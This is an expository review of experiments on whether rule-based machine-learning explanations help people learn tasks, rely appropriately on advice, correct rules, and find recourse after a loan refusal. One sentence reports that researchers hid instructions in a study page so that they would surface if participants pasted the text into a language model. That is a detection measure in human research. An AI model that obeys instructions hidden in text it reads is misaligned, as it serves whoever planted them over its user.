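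Ai and colleagues recruited 90 online workers and analysed the 58 whose initial scores were close to average, with 29 in each group. The explanations made no significant difference to performance on positions winnable in one move. They improved performance on two-move wins (p = 0.028) and reduced it on three-move wins (p = 0.005).

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Testing three types of position gives three chances to find a difference by luck. A simple correction is to multiply each p-value by three. The harm would still be significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.015, but the benefit would not, at 0.084. A separate sample of university students was too small to help, with only two people studying alone and seven receiving explanations.

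Participants also described their strategies in writing. No description of a three-move win met the researchers' standard for high quality. For two-move wins, 2 of the 37 descriptions by online workers who had seen explanations met it, compared with 1 of 33 by those who had not. Among the students, the figures were 9 of 23 and 1 of 9. Ai and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved these descriptions, but the two groups of online workers hardly differed.

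They attribute the harm to people learning only part of the three-move rule. Similarly, a new loan officer might remember that arrears block the second clause but forget the guarantor clause, and so refuse people whom the policy approves. An officer who had only seen past cases might at least remember one that was approved because of a guarantor.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps only if the theory is small enough for people to learn and applying it is easier than working out the answer without it. They call this range the cognitive window. Both limits are conjectures, which they test on the same Island Game results.

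The limit on size assumes that people learn by searching through possible theories, and that they can search only so many:

B = mⁿ · p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Here m is the number of clause templates, p is the number of available predicates, j is the largest number of conditions in a clause, and n is the largest number of the theory's clauses that everyone in the group can understand.

The formula comes from counting the choices for a single clause. A clause uses one of m templates, each with up to 1 + j places for a predicate, one for the conclusion and j for the conditions. With p ways to fill each place, there are at most m · p¹⁺ʲ possible clauses. Choosing n clauses raises this number to the power of n.

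For the game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses. Ai and colleagues estimate that the students could handle four clauses and the online workers two, so the limit B is 32⁴ = 1,048,576 theories for the students and 32² = 1,024 for the workers. The three-move rule has seven clauses, which gives 32⁷, or about 34 billion, possible theories. The conjecture is that an explanation does harm when the number of possible theories exceeds B, as it does here for both groups.

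The large numbers make this look more precise than it is. Because m, p and j are the same on both sides, the comparison depends only on whether seven is more than two or four, so the formula adds little to the claim that people have trouble learning more than n clauses. Ai and colleagues also estimated n from how much of the rules participants could describe after the training, so the harm in the same experiment is not an independent test of the limit.

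The three-clause loan theory exceeds the online workers' limit, but it seems unlikely to be too big for the lender or to do harm when explained. Its clauses require only a few facts about the applicant, whereas the game's clauses require players to imagine future moves.

The other limit concerns the mental effort of applying a theory, which Ai and colleagues call its cognitive cost. They estimate it by adding up the symbols that a program handles as it runs:

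- A variable costs 1.
- A constant costs 1 for each character or digit.
- A predicate costs 1 plus the cost of everything in its brackets.
- The final "true" or "false" costs 1.

One of their examples is a single move in noughts and crosses. The board is `b(x,x,o,e,x,e,o,e,o)`, where `e` is an empty square. Its cost is 10, counting 1 for `b` and 1 for each of the nine squares.

| Step | Calculation | Cost |
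|---|---|---|
| Ask for a move from this board to some new board S | 1 for `move` + 10 for the board + 1 for S | 12 |
| Find a move to a particular new board | 1 for `move` + 10 for the old board + 10 for the new one | 21 |
| Finish with "true" | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

In this example, the program puts an `x` in the middle of the bottom row and wins.

The conjecture compares the computation needed to run the explained theory with that needed to run a solution that uses as few supplied concepts as possible. In the game, the minimal solution uses only which moves are legal and which boards are won, so it has to look ahead at the opponent's replies. MIPlain can also count pairs, so its two-move and three-move rules need less looking ahead and less computation. Pairs are irrelevant to one-move wins, so MIPlain's rule for them needs no less computation than the minimal solution, and the conjecture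 predicts no benefit.

Together, the two limits match the results for all three types of position. But Ai and colleagues treat the lack of a significant benefit on one-move wins as confirming their prediction, although a trial with 29 people per group could easily miss a small benefit. The cost measure also leaves out the work of counting pairs, because it assumes the program looks up the number, whereas a person has to check each island and resource.

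### Teaching a sorting method in stages

People might find a large theory easier to learn in parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with merge sort, which sorts by repeatedly combining short ordered lists into longer ones. To merge two ordered lists, you compare their first items, take the smaller one, and repeat until one list is empty. You then add the rest of the other list.

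Participants had to put pictures of fruit in order of weight. They could not see the weights but could compare two fruits at a time on a balance. Some learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. In each group, about half also saw explanations of merging based on rules from a version of Metagol. Nobody received explanations of sorting, and everyone took the sorting test last.

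Ai and colleagues recruited 124 online workers and analysed the results of the 79 who had scored close to average on a pattern-reasoning test. This left three groups of 20 and one of 19. The score for each question measured how closely a participant's order matched the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match. For example, the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 has one item out of place and scores 0.657.

People who learned merging first did significantly better on the sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores for merging or sorting.

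Ai and colleagues explain the effect of the order by extending their idea about searching through theories. The machine learner needed five clauses and six predicates to define sorting from scratch, but three clauses and eight predicates once it had learned merging. By their measure, this reduces the search, because 3 × ln 8 (about 6.2) is less than 5 × ln 6 (about 9.0). A lender could similarly teach its loan officers what arrears means before introducing the clauses about approval.

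However, the timing of the lessons may account for some or all of the difference. The sorting test came last, so people who learned merging first had practised sorting just before it, while the others had practised merging in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that people may remember recent lessons better and that their design could not fully rule this out. Giving everyone the same gap between sorting practice and the test would help separate the two explanations.

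Ai and colleagues also identified how people sorted by matching each person's comparisons on the balance to 24 versions of known sorting methods. Among those who learned merging first and saw the explanations, the number who used something like quick sort, another efficient method, rose from 7 during training to 13 in the test (p = 0.031). Their answers using it averaged 0.834, compared with 0.729 for their other answers. The researchers take this as evidence that explanations helped people develop a better strategy.

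This evidence is weak. The group that learned merging first *without* explanations averaged 0.872 when using something like merge sort and 0.827 otherwise, so its weaker answers scored about as well as the explained group's better ones. The number of people using merge sort in this group rose from 2 to 9, but oddly, the explanations of merging did not produce a similar rise. The paper also reports only the most distinctive changes in strategy from a larger set of analyses, which makes it more likely that some of them arose by chance.

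According to the cognitive window account, the explanations of merging did not help because the explained method took no less mental effort than what people would have done anyway. The trial tested a prediction made in advance, but the prediction was that there would be no benefit, so a trial too small to detect a benefit would seem to confirm it.

The sorting example also shows a problem with the cost measure. Ai and colleagues calculate a cost of 60 for the start of merging two single numbers, where the program puts one number in each of two bags. This is nearly twice the cost of the winning move in noughts and crosses, although most people would surely find it easier. The cost is high because the program's description of the situation includes the bags, its memory and a count of comparisons. A programmer could change the cost by describing the situation differently, without making the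 task easier for a person.

### Explanations written by language models

The students in the chemistry experiment saw Metagol's clauses directly, but for the Island Game and sorting trials, people had to write templates to turn the learned rules into explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, first posted in September 2025, reports an attempt to automate this work. Its participants learned to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible.

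Each test adds power at a chosen point in the circuit. If the bulb lights up, the fault is before that point, and otherwise it is somewhere else. The best test divides the possible faults as evenly as it can. If p is now the share of possible faults in the smaller group, the expected information from a test, in bits, is

information = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives about 0.54 bits. Participants chose which test to run first on each circuit. The researchers scored each choice by how informative the test was, from 0 for a test that gave no information to 1 for the best test available.

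An ILP system called Hopper learned five short programs for choosing tests. Two language models trained on computer code described the programs in plain English, and another model combined the descriptions into an explanation. Three models then rated the explanations from 1 to 10. People checked the top quarter for errors and chose one for each of the three lessons.

The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took too long, which left 144:

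- 40 studied without explanations
- 62 received the language models' explanations
- 42 received short explanations written by experts

All three groups saw feedback on their answers during the lessons. The feedback for the two groups with explanations also highlighted relevant parts of the circuit. To catch people using AI, the researchers hid instructions in the page that would appear only if someone copied its text into a language model.

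After the lessons, everyone answered five questions about circuits, five about finding a blockage in a network of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The last two tasks tested whether people could apply the strategy to other kinds of problem. The groups did not differ significantly on any task in the preregistered main analysis.

| Task | H (Kruskal–Wallis test) | p |
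|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 2.28 | 0.32 |
| Water pipes | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Ordered list | 1.77 | 0.41 |

This means that neither the language models' explanations nor the experts' improved scores significantly in the sample as a whole.

In exploratory analyses, the researchers divided participants by how well they did on their first question, which gave 56 strong starters and 88 weak ones. Strong starters given expert explanations did better on circuits than those who studied alone (p = 0.046) and those given the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation. Strong starters given the language models' explanations did no better than those who studied alone (p = 0.75).

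These results justify another trial, but they do not show that expert explanations work. If the strong starters were spread evenly across the groups, only about 16 of them had expert explanations. The "first question" also seems to have come after the lessons, so the explanations could already have affected who counted as a strong starter.

The analyses of the other two tasks used even smaller groups. On the ordered list, expert explanations helped strong starters who read slowly. On the water pipes, the advantage over studying alone was borderline (p = 0.052) and appeared only on the harder questions, among strong starters who read *quickly*. With so many ways to divide the participants, some differences were likely to appear by chance.

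### Why the highly rated explanations did not help

The judge models rated the automated explanations higher than the templates from the Island Game and sorting trials. They also generally preferred the automated explanations to those by a single model that had not seen the program descriptions. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* concludes that such ratings do not predict how much people learn, and suggests that the automated explanations were too long and complex for the task.

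For the lesson on choosing the best test, the experts wrote 38 words and the language model wrote over 300. The experts told people to note the sizes of the two groups that each test would produce and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model introduced a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", then listed steps for using them. The judges were told to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, so it is not surprising that they liked this kind of answer.

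One of the selected explanations also appears to be wrong. The lesson on dividing a circuit into two groups should group the gates whose power reaches the bulb only through the test point, but the language model's explanation groups the gates that *receive* power only from the test point. Both methods divide a single line of gates the same way, but they can divide a branching circuit differently.

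For example, suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which needs power from both, and the test point is just after gate 1. If adding power there lights the bulb, gate 1 must be faulty and gates 2 and 3 fine. But gate 2 also feeds gate 3, so no gate receives power only from the test point. Someone who followed the language model's explanation would wrongly conclude that gates 2 and 3 might still be faulty. The trial therefore cannot show whether people failed to benefit because the explanations were too long or because one of them taught the wrong method.

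The judges could miss errors of this kind. In one example from the paper, an incorrect explanation for choosing tests scored 8, 6 and 9 out of 10. The language models in the pipeline are much less capable than current ones, which would probably make fewer mistakes. But more capable judges with the same instructions might still reward unnecessary detail.

The evidence for a gap between ratings and learning has limits too. The paper does not report ratings for the experts' explanations, which the judges used as reference answers, so it is unclear whether the judges would have preferred the language models' versions. The judges also read the older templates without the pictures that had accompanied them in the earlier trials. Researchers would need to test many explanations with different ratings on people to find out how well ratings predict learning. For now, a lender that used a language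 model to choose between two refusal letters would have little reason to think that Ana would understand the chosen letter better than the other.

### Learning a skill and understanding a refusal

The strongest evidence that people can learn from a machine's theory is still the 2018 experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (August 2026) cites it as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The later trials found one benefit of explanations that may be due to chance, one harmful effect and several results with no significant difference. Stephen Muggleton and Ute Schmid co-authored all four papers, and Lun Ai led the last three. Replications by researchers outside this network would be valuable, especially of the harmful effect, because it suggests that even a correct explanation can do harm.

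The chemistry, Island Game and merging tasks also used correct learned rules and examples without mistakes. Lending records do contain mistakes, so a theory learned from them could be faulty, and loan officers who learned it well would repeat its errors. The Island Game and sorting analyses also left out about a third of participants because their initial scores were too high or too low, so these results may not apply to people who find a task very easy or very hard. A lender would most need to adapt its explanations for those people.

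None of the trials isolated the effect of learning *symbolic* rules. In the chemistry experiment, a sentence from a teacher saying that two reactions in a row make a pair exothermic might have worked as well as, or better than, Metagol's four clauses. To show that a rule learner has an advantage, a trial would have to compare the learner's explanations with equally short ones based on another kind of model.

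The trials are more relevant to loan officers than to Ana. She could learn to predict the lender's decisions about other people without finding out that it had recorded her three missed payments by mistake. She could also do badly on a test about other applicants even if one sentence about arrears and guarantors had helped her fully understand her own refusal.

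## Whether rule explanations improve decisions made with a system's advice

A loan officer who uses the system every day sees an application, the system's advice and the rule behind it, then accepts or overrules the advice. She can do this without memorising the system's theory. The rule might help her notice that the advice is wrong, or it might only make wrong advice more convincing.

### Right and wrong advice

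Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose the officer handles 100 applications, and a later review finds that the advice was right for 80 and wrong for 20. These invented figures show how she might do without an explanation, with one that mainly persuades her, and with one that exposes mistakes:

| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Right advice overruled | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice overruled | Correct decisions |
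|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 78 |
| Persuasive | 78 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 80 |
| Exposes mistakes | 74 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 86 |

The officer decides correctly when she accepts right advice or overrules wrong advice. Without an explanation, she makes 78 correct decisions, slightly fewer than if she had accepted all the advice. The persuasive explanation raises this to 80, although she now catches two mistakes instead of six. An experimenter who counted only correct decisions would report an improvement and miss that the officer now does little more than agree with the system.

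To catch a mistake, the officer usually needs information that the system lacks. Suppose Ana's file contains a letter from her bank admitting that it mishandled her direct debit three times. If the explanation mentions arrears, the officer can see that the letter matters. Without such information, she can improve on the system's advice only if she knows that one of its rules is wrong, for example because the cut-off for arrears should be three missed payments instead of two.

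### Rules and examples for insulin advice

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested people with a fictitious insulin-advice system whose cut-offs were wrong in this way. The participants, who did not have diabetes, imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and chose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual before a meal. The system based its advice on fixed rules about such things as exercise, sleep and temperature.

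The researchers ran two experiments, each with 45 people in three equal groups. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule stating the cut-off that had decided the advice, such as the temperature above which the advice would have been different. The third group saw two similar past cases, one on each side of the cut-off. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand.

The first experiment tested understanding. After 18 practice cases, people saw 30 new cases without advice. They predicted what the system would advise and picked which of three facts would decide that advice.

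The second experiment tested persuasion and accuracy with different people. Some of the system's cut-offs were slightly off, so its advice was right only two-thirds of the time. For example, people needed a higher dose above 26 °C, but the system applied its heat rule only above 31 °C. During practice, participants learned after each decision whether it was right. They then made 30 more decisions with the system's advice. The rule explanations stated the faulty cut-offs, so a careful participant might have worked out where the advice was wrong.

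| What the researchers measured | Rules compared with no explanation | Examples compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the deciding fact | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Predicting the advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling of understanding | Higher (p = 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Following the advice | More often (p = 0.049) | More often (p < 0.001) |
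| Correct decisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The rules helped people identify which fact decided the system's advice, but did not make them significantly better at predicting that advice. (The paper prints the same test statistic for both results, which must be a misprint, because that value would make the second result highly significant too.) The task may have been too easy to show much benefit, because people without explanations already picked the deciding fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

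The rules also made people feel they understood the system better, but this feeling was almost uncorrelated with how well they predicted its advice (r = −0.007). A loan officer who says the clauses make sense to her may therefore be no better than her colleagues at predicting the system's decisions.

The evidence that examples persuade people is stronger than the evidence that rules do. The result for rules only just reaches significance, and van der Waa and colleagues obtained it after excluding one person who had followed only a third of the advice. They report that this exclusion affected the result.

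They counted how often people followed the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Combining this count with the number of correct decisions shows what happened to the wrong advice. Let a be the share of right advice that people accept and b the share of wrong advice that they accept. With advice that is right two-thirds of the time and only two options to choose from,

share of advice followed = ⅔a + ⅓b

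share of decisions correct = ⅔a + ⅓(1 − b)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes a, and rearranging gives

change in b = 1.5 × (change in share followed − change in share correct)

So people accept more wrong advice whenever an explanation raises the share of advice they follow by more than it raises the share of decisions they get right. If they follow 10 percentage points more of the advice and their accuracy stays the same, they must be accepting 15 points more of the wrong advice. This supports the paper's conclusion that the explanations seemed to persuade people even when the advice was incorrect. But with 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

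Several participants said the explanations were useful but didn't give the reason behind a rule. Medical students had the same trouble with MYCIN's rule about tetracycline. The explanations also covered one decision at a time, so a loan officer who can read all three clauses might predict the system's advice better than these participants did. She still would not know the reasons for the clauses.

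### If-then explanations of opaque models

The insulin system followed the rules that people saw. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues instead tested rules that explained opaque models. They used a method called anchors, which looks for a few facts about a case that are enough to keep the model's prediction the same when the other facts change. An anchor is therefore similar to a sufficient reason.

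The researchers recruited 300 online workers. Half judged whether people in census data had a high income, and half judged whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend. For each dataset, 50 workers had no help, 50 saw a model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an anchor. Everyone judged 50 cases and found out after each one whether they had been right.

On the census data, the model was right about 84% of the time. People did significantly better with its predictions than without them, but adding anchors made no significant further difference (p = 0.28). On COMPAS, the model was right about 69% of the time and people without help about 64%, which left little room for improvement. Neither the predictions nor the anchors had a significant effect.

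The experiment also tested reliance more directly. People could sometimes tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, but the anchors didn't significantly improve this ability. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect of explanations but could have missed a small one. The case descriptions came from the same datasets as the model's inputs, so people had no information the model lacked, such as the letter from Ana's bank. A loan officer with access to the whole file might benefit more from an explanation.

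Earlier experiments reviewed by Alufaisan and colleagues had mixed results. Explanations improved decisions when people judged the fat content of food from pictures or tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They gave no extra benefit in a study of reoffending and loan outcomes, the closest to the lender's problem. In two other studies, on house prices and incomes, there was some evidence that explanations made decisions worse.

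The work on house prices by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues is especially relevant to readable models. Lage and colleagues report that people found it harder to predict a model's output if the model was opaque or its explanation was longer. A short, transparent model was therefore easier to follow. But being able to predict a model's estimate for a house doesn't tell a buyer whether the price is right, and the same research gives little reason to expect that showing people such a model improves their decisions.

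### A task in which explanations helped

*Explaining Machine Learned Relational Concepts in Visual Domains* (Thaler and Schmid, 2021) reports a better result. In an invented archaeological task, 190 people online classified ancient grave sites from aerial views. The right answer depended partly on relations between objects in the picture, just as the loan theory's first clause depends on a relation between the applicant and a guarantor. The researchers varied whether people received verbal explanations and whether they received information about the system's errors.

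People who received explanations better understood which factors determined the classification. They and the system also performed better together on new cases, and they were more confident in their decisions and trusted the system more.

The result probably differs partly because nobody could have known in advance how to classify these sites, while participants in the insulin experiment could often guess the deciding fact from common sense. This would fit the lesson from DARPA's programme that explanations help only when a task is hard enough for people to need them. It would also fit the 2018 chemistry experiment, in which students could apply a relational rule but rarely found it themselves. Ute Schmid co-authored both the chemistry experiment and the site-classification study, so their results come from overlapping groups of researchers.

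Joint performance can improve even if people don't get better at judging when to rely on the system. In the table of invented figures, the persuasive explanation raised the loan officer's score by making her accept nearly all of the system's advice. Greater trust and confidence are good if people also reject more of the system's mistakes, but a loan officer who became more confident for any other reason could be harder to correct.

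### Whether rules do better than other explanations

There is little evidence that rules improve decisions more than other kinds of explanation do. In the direct comparison by van der Waa and colleagues, rules helped people identify the deciding fact better than examples did. Rules also appeared slightly less persuasive, which would be an advantage when a third of the advice is wrong, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068). Examples increased correct decisions more than rules did, although neither increase was significant.

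Other formats have not clearly done better. He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that used analogies and found no quantitative support for the benefits they expected, although participants' comments suggested that good analogies could help non-experts.

One advantage of rules from a self-explanatory system is that the system used them to make its decisions. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), misleading explanations manipulated domain experts' trust in an opaque model. A surrogate could mislead loan officers in the same way.

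A true explanation can still lead people to accept bad advice. In the insulin experiment, the rule explanations accurately stated the system's cut-offs, but the cut-offs were wrong. Similarly, a loan officer might read "arrears: two missed payments" beside a refusal, confirm that the applicant missed two payments, and accept the advice without checking whether two missed payments justify a refusal.

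### After-action review

In these experiments, people could use an explanation or ignore it. Researchers at Oregon State University found that a set procedure for using explanations made a large difference. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, summarises the studies that led them to this procedure.

They first looked for the best type of explanation. In a simple strategy game, 124 people watched an agent trained by trial and error choose which quarter of the board to attack. Each person saw either a map of what the agent was focusing on, bars showing the rewards it predicted, both, or neither. Only people who saw both described the agent's workings significantly better than those who saw neither. People's success at predicting the agent's next move varied so much from one decision to the next that no type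 of explanation was clearly best.

The team then built an agent that plans by looking ahead through a tree of possible moves. The full tree explains each choice but is far too big to read, so the researchers displayed a simplified version. Eleven people who saw it made 48 comments that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from eleven people whose agent did not look ahead. People still had to work out for themselves how to use what they saw.

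For this, the researchers adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises. Their version has seven steps. At the lender, it might go like this:

1. A facilitator explains what kind of decision the system makes.
2. The facilitator explains its objective, such as approving people who will repay.
3. Before seeing the advice on a past application, the officer writes down what she thinks should happen. For a high earner with two missed payments, she writes "approve".
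4. She notes what did happen, which was that the system advised refusal.
5. She uses the explanation to say why. The system counted two missed payments as arrears.
6. She writes down what she has learned from this case, perhaps that the cut-off looks too strict.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for other applications, she writes down when she would and wouldn't rely on the system.

Step 3 matters because an officer who has already written "approve" has to explain the disagreement with the system's refusal, whereas one who sees the refusal first can look for reasons to support it.

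To test the review procedure, the researchers asked experienced strategy game players with no background in AI to look for ten real flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some used the procedure. Those who used it reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others (p < 0.0001). They also found significantly more of the ten flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports described real flaws.

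The improvement could still come from the extra attention that answering any written questions would require. Dodge and colleagues say they did not separately test the effect of predicting the agent's move. Their agent played a game and was not a rule learner, and players could study its moves at leisure. A loan officer with 30 applications to process wouldn't have time to write an essay about each one. But the lender could run a review on past applications before introducing the system, and then tell all its officers which advice to double-check.

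### Correcting the rules

Overruling the system corrects one decision, but correcting the rule also changes the advice for later applicants in the same position. If the review convinces the lender that arrears should start at three missed payments, the lender can change the theory in several ways.

- **Edit the clause.** Somebody replaces the 2 in the third clause with a 3. This works immediately, but if the lender later runs the learner again on the same six cases, the 2 will come back.
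- **Add an example.** The officer adds a high earner with two missed payments whom the lender should approve. The learner then moves the cut-off for arrears to three. This correction survives retraining.
- **Add a constraint.** The officer tells the learner which theories to rule out. If the records showed that only Ana had recently changed jobs, for example, she could forbid rules that mention job changes, and the learner could no longer blame Ana's refusal on her new job.

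Some systems let people question their rules but not make such changes. In the dialogue system by Finzel and colleagues, for example, the learned rules don't allow for carnivorous plants. Someone who knows about Venus flytraps could notice the gap but couldn't correct it by asking questions.

Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, discuss a medical system with the same limitation. Neural networks looked for signs of disease in chest X-rays, and a decision tree used those signs to predict whether the patient had Covid. A senior radiologist assessed the prediction and the explanation for 30 images:

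| Radiologist's view of the explanation | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The radiologist would have accepted 17 of the 21 right predictions and none of the five wrong ones by accepting only those with a sufficient explanation. These figures may overstate how well the explanations separate right predictions from wrong ones, because the same radiologist judged both the predictions and the explanations. A doctor who thinks a prediction is wrong is unlikely to call its explanation sufficient. To find out whether the explanations helped, the researchers would also need the radiologist's decisions on similar images without explanations.

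One of the rejected explanations shows why a readable rule may not be enough to correct a mistake. The system had ruled out Covid partly because it rated the probability of air-space opacification (cloudy areas in the lung) as low, but the radiologist could see opacification in the upper right lung. The mistake may have been in the network that supplied this probability rather than in the decision tree, in which case editing the tree wouldn't fix it. The system also had no way to revise its model in response to the radiologist's comments.

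Baskar and colleagues propose a protocol in which a person and a machine take turns sending each other a prediction and an explanation. Each can ratify the other's message, refute it, reject it, or revise their own view. The exchange counts as intelligible to the person if she ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects, and as intelligible both ways if the same also holds for the machine's replies. Of the 30 X-ray exchanges, 17 were intelligible to the radiologist in this sense.

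This is a useful way to record corrections, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Under Baskar and colleagues' conditions, a machine that revises its theory to agree with a person counts as having improved. Suppose a strict loan officer insists on refusing anyone who has ever missed a payment, and the learner adds that rule. The officer ratifies the new theory, so the exchange counts as intelligible in both directions, but the lender now refuses Eve, whom it used to approve.

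Other results measure how a model performs after people have contributed their knowledge. Baskar and colleagues describe drug design experiments that gave neural networks chemical knowledge as logical statements. One type of network improved on 71 of 73 datasets and another on 63. This is strong evidence that knowledge in logical form can help a learner, but people supplied the knowledge before training rather than to correct a rule they had read. Chemists also couldn't understand the resulting models, so they would have had trouble checking how the networks used that knowledge.

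Stammer (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, comes closer to correcting a mistake that an explanation has revealed. The experiments used pictures of objects in which some features matched the right answer only by coincidence. Explanations that described objects and their properties exposed coincidences that highlighting areas of the picture did not, and feedback in the same terms could steer the model away from them. A lender could use such feedback if its network had learned to recognise one bank's statements instead of missed payments. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, also argue that highlighted pixels are not expressive enough when an answer depends on how parts of an image relate.

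These results show that models can make good use of human input, but a lender would also need to know how often its officers' corrections are right. Checking an edit against past decisions would catch some errors, such as the strict officer's rule, because the lender approved Eve even though she has missed one payment. It wouldn't help with the change from two missed payments to three, which doesn't alter any of the six recorded decisions. For that edit, the lender would have to rely on the officer's judgment or find more cases.

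## Explanations that let a person change the outcome

A loan officer who thinks a rule is wrong can ask the lender to edit it, but Ana can get the loan only by changing the facts about herself that the rules use. Researchers call the steps a person can take to get a different decision *recourse*.

### The changes that would reverse a refusal

An applicant needs to satisfy only one of the two `approve` clauses, so we can find the minimal changes by listing the conditions the applicant fails in each clause. The table includes Jan, who has low income, three missed payments and no guarantor.

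| Applicant | Needed for the guarantor clause | Needed for the high-income clause |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A guarantor with high income | At most one missed payment |
| Cal | A guarantor with high income | High income |
| Jan | A guarantor with high income | High income and at most one missed payment |

With more clauses, we would also have to discard any entry that contained another. The method stays quick for a long theory of this kind, because every clause leads to approval and the applicant needs to satisfy only one. Rule lists don't have this advantage.

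The table doesn't show which changes are possible. Ana may not know anybody with a high income who would take on her debt, and her missed payments may also be beyond her control. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a customer who would have got a loan if they had not defaulted in the previous five years. The customer can't undo a default and can only wait.

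It also doesn't show how difficult a change would be or how long it would last. Cal could reach a high income through a three-month contract that ends long before the loan does. Under the theory, this counts the same as a high income from a permanent job.

### Recourse as the cheapest permitted action

Ustun and colleagues (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat recourse as a problem of minimising cost. Write x for the facts about an applicant, f for the system that decides, and A(x) for the set of actions open to this applicant. The problem is to find the action a that

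minimises cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

Here x + a means the applicant's facts after the action. To solve this for Ana, suppose that each missed payment was £300 and that the lender stops counting it once she makes it up. Her aunt has a high income and might act as guarantor. Ana puts the cost of using a guarantor at £800, made up of £300 for legal advice and the £500 she would pay to avoid asking her aunt.

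| Action | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | Refuse |
| Make up one payment, leaving two | £300 | Refuse |
| Make up two payments, leaving one | £600 | Approve |
| Ask her aunt | £800 | Approve |
| Make up all three payments | £900 | Approve |

Ana's easiest solution is to make up two missed payments. If the lender still counts payments as missed after borrowers make them up, this no longer helps, and the solution is to ask her aunt. If her aunt also refuses, Ana has no recourse. The theory is the same in all three cases, so somebody has to specify separately which actions are permitted and how hard each one is.

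Ustun and colleagues studied linear classifiers, which add up points for each fact and approve anyone above a threshold. They prove that if applicants can raise or lower one of the scored facts without limit, they all have recourse, because a large enough change will outweigh everything else. Real incomes have limits, however. The result also doesn't apply to rules. Ana's income is already high, and no pay rise would get her past the arrears condition.

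They also show how a linear classifier can leave some people with no way to change its decision. Suppose an applicant needs three points, can earn one for each of three good habits, and loses two for a past bankruptcy. Someone who has been bankrupt can never score more than one. A rule-based lender could apply the same policy by putting `not bankrupt(X)` in every `approve` clause. Anyone reading the clauses would see that a past bankruptcy rules out approval, whereas working this out from the points system takes some arithmetic.

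### Distance, cost and cause

An earlier method measures distance instead of cost. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, such as "if your income had been $51,000 and not $48,000, you would have got the loan". They had three aims: to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one in future. As the title suggests, the method needs only the ability to run the model on altered facts. It looks for altered facts c that minimise

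loss(f(c), approve) + Σⱼ |xⱼ − cⱼ| / MADⱼ

The loss is high when the model's output for c is far from approval. The sum adds up the size of the change in each fact, divided by MADⱼ. MADⱼ is the median absolute deviation of fact j, which measures how much that fact varies between people. If the MAD for income is £8,000, raising Cal's income by £6,000 counts as 0.75. If the MAD for missed payments is 1, removing two of Ana's missed payments counts as 2.

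On this measure Cal's pay rise is the smaller change, though Ana could probably find £600 sooner than Cal could find a better job. The measure depends on how much applicants differ, which has little to do with how hard it is for any of them to change. It also fails for guarantors if most applicants have none, because the median absolute deviation is then zero and the formula divides by it. A programmer has to choose some other weight.

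Both methods assume a person can change one fact without affecting the others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, replace the search for the nearest altered facts with a search for the *intervention* that takes the least effort. An intervention sets one or more facts to chosen values and lets the others respond through a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how the facts affect each other.

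Take Jan, who needs both a high income and fewer missed payments to satisfy the high-income clause. Suppose that high income means £30,000 and that missed payments follow the invented equation

missed payments = U − income / 5

with income in thousands of pounds. U stands for everything else about a person's circumstances. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use Jan's record to find U. With an income of 20 and three missed payments, U = 3 + 4 = 7.
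2. Set income to 30.
3. Work out the rest, keeping U at 7. Missed payments = 7 − 6 = 1.

A better-paid job alone would therefore be enough, because Jan could use the extra money to catch up. A method that treated the two facts as independent would have produced two actions for Jan to take.

Acting on an explanation can also have side effects that hurt the person's chances. If Cal moves to another city for a better-paid job and misses two payments during the move, Cal will have a high income but be in arrears, so the lender will refuse again.

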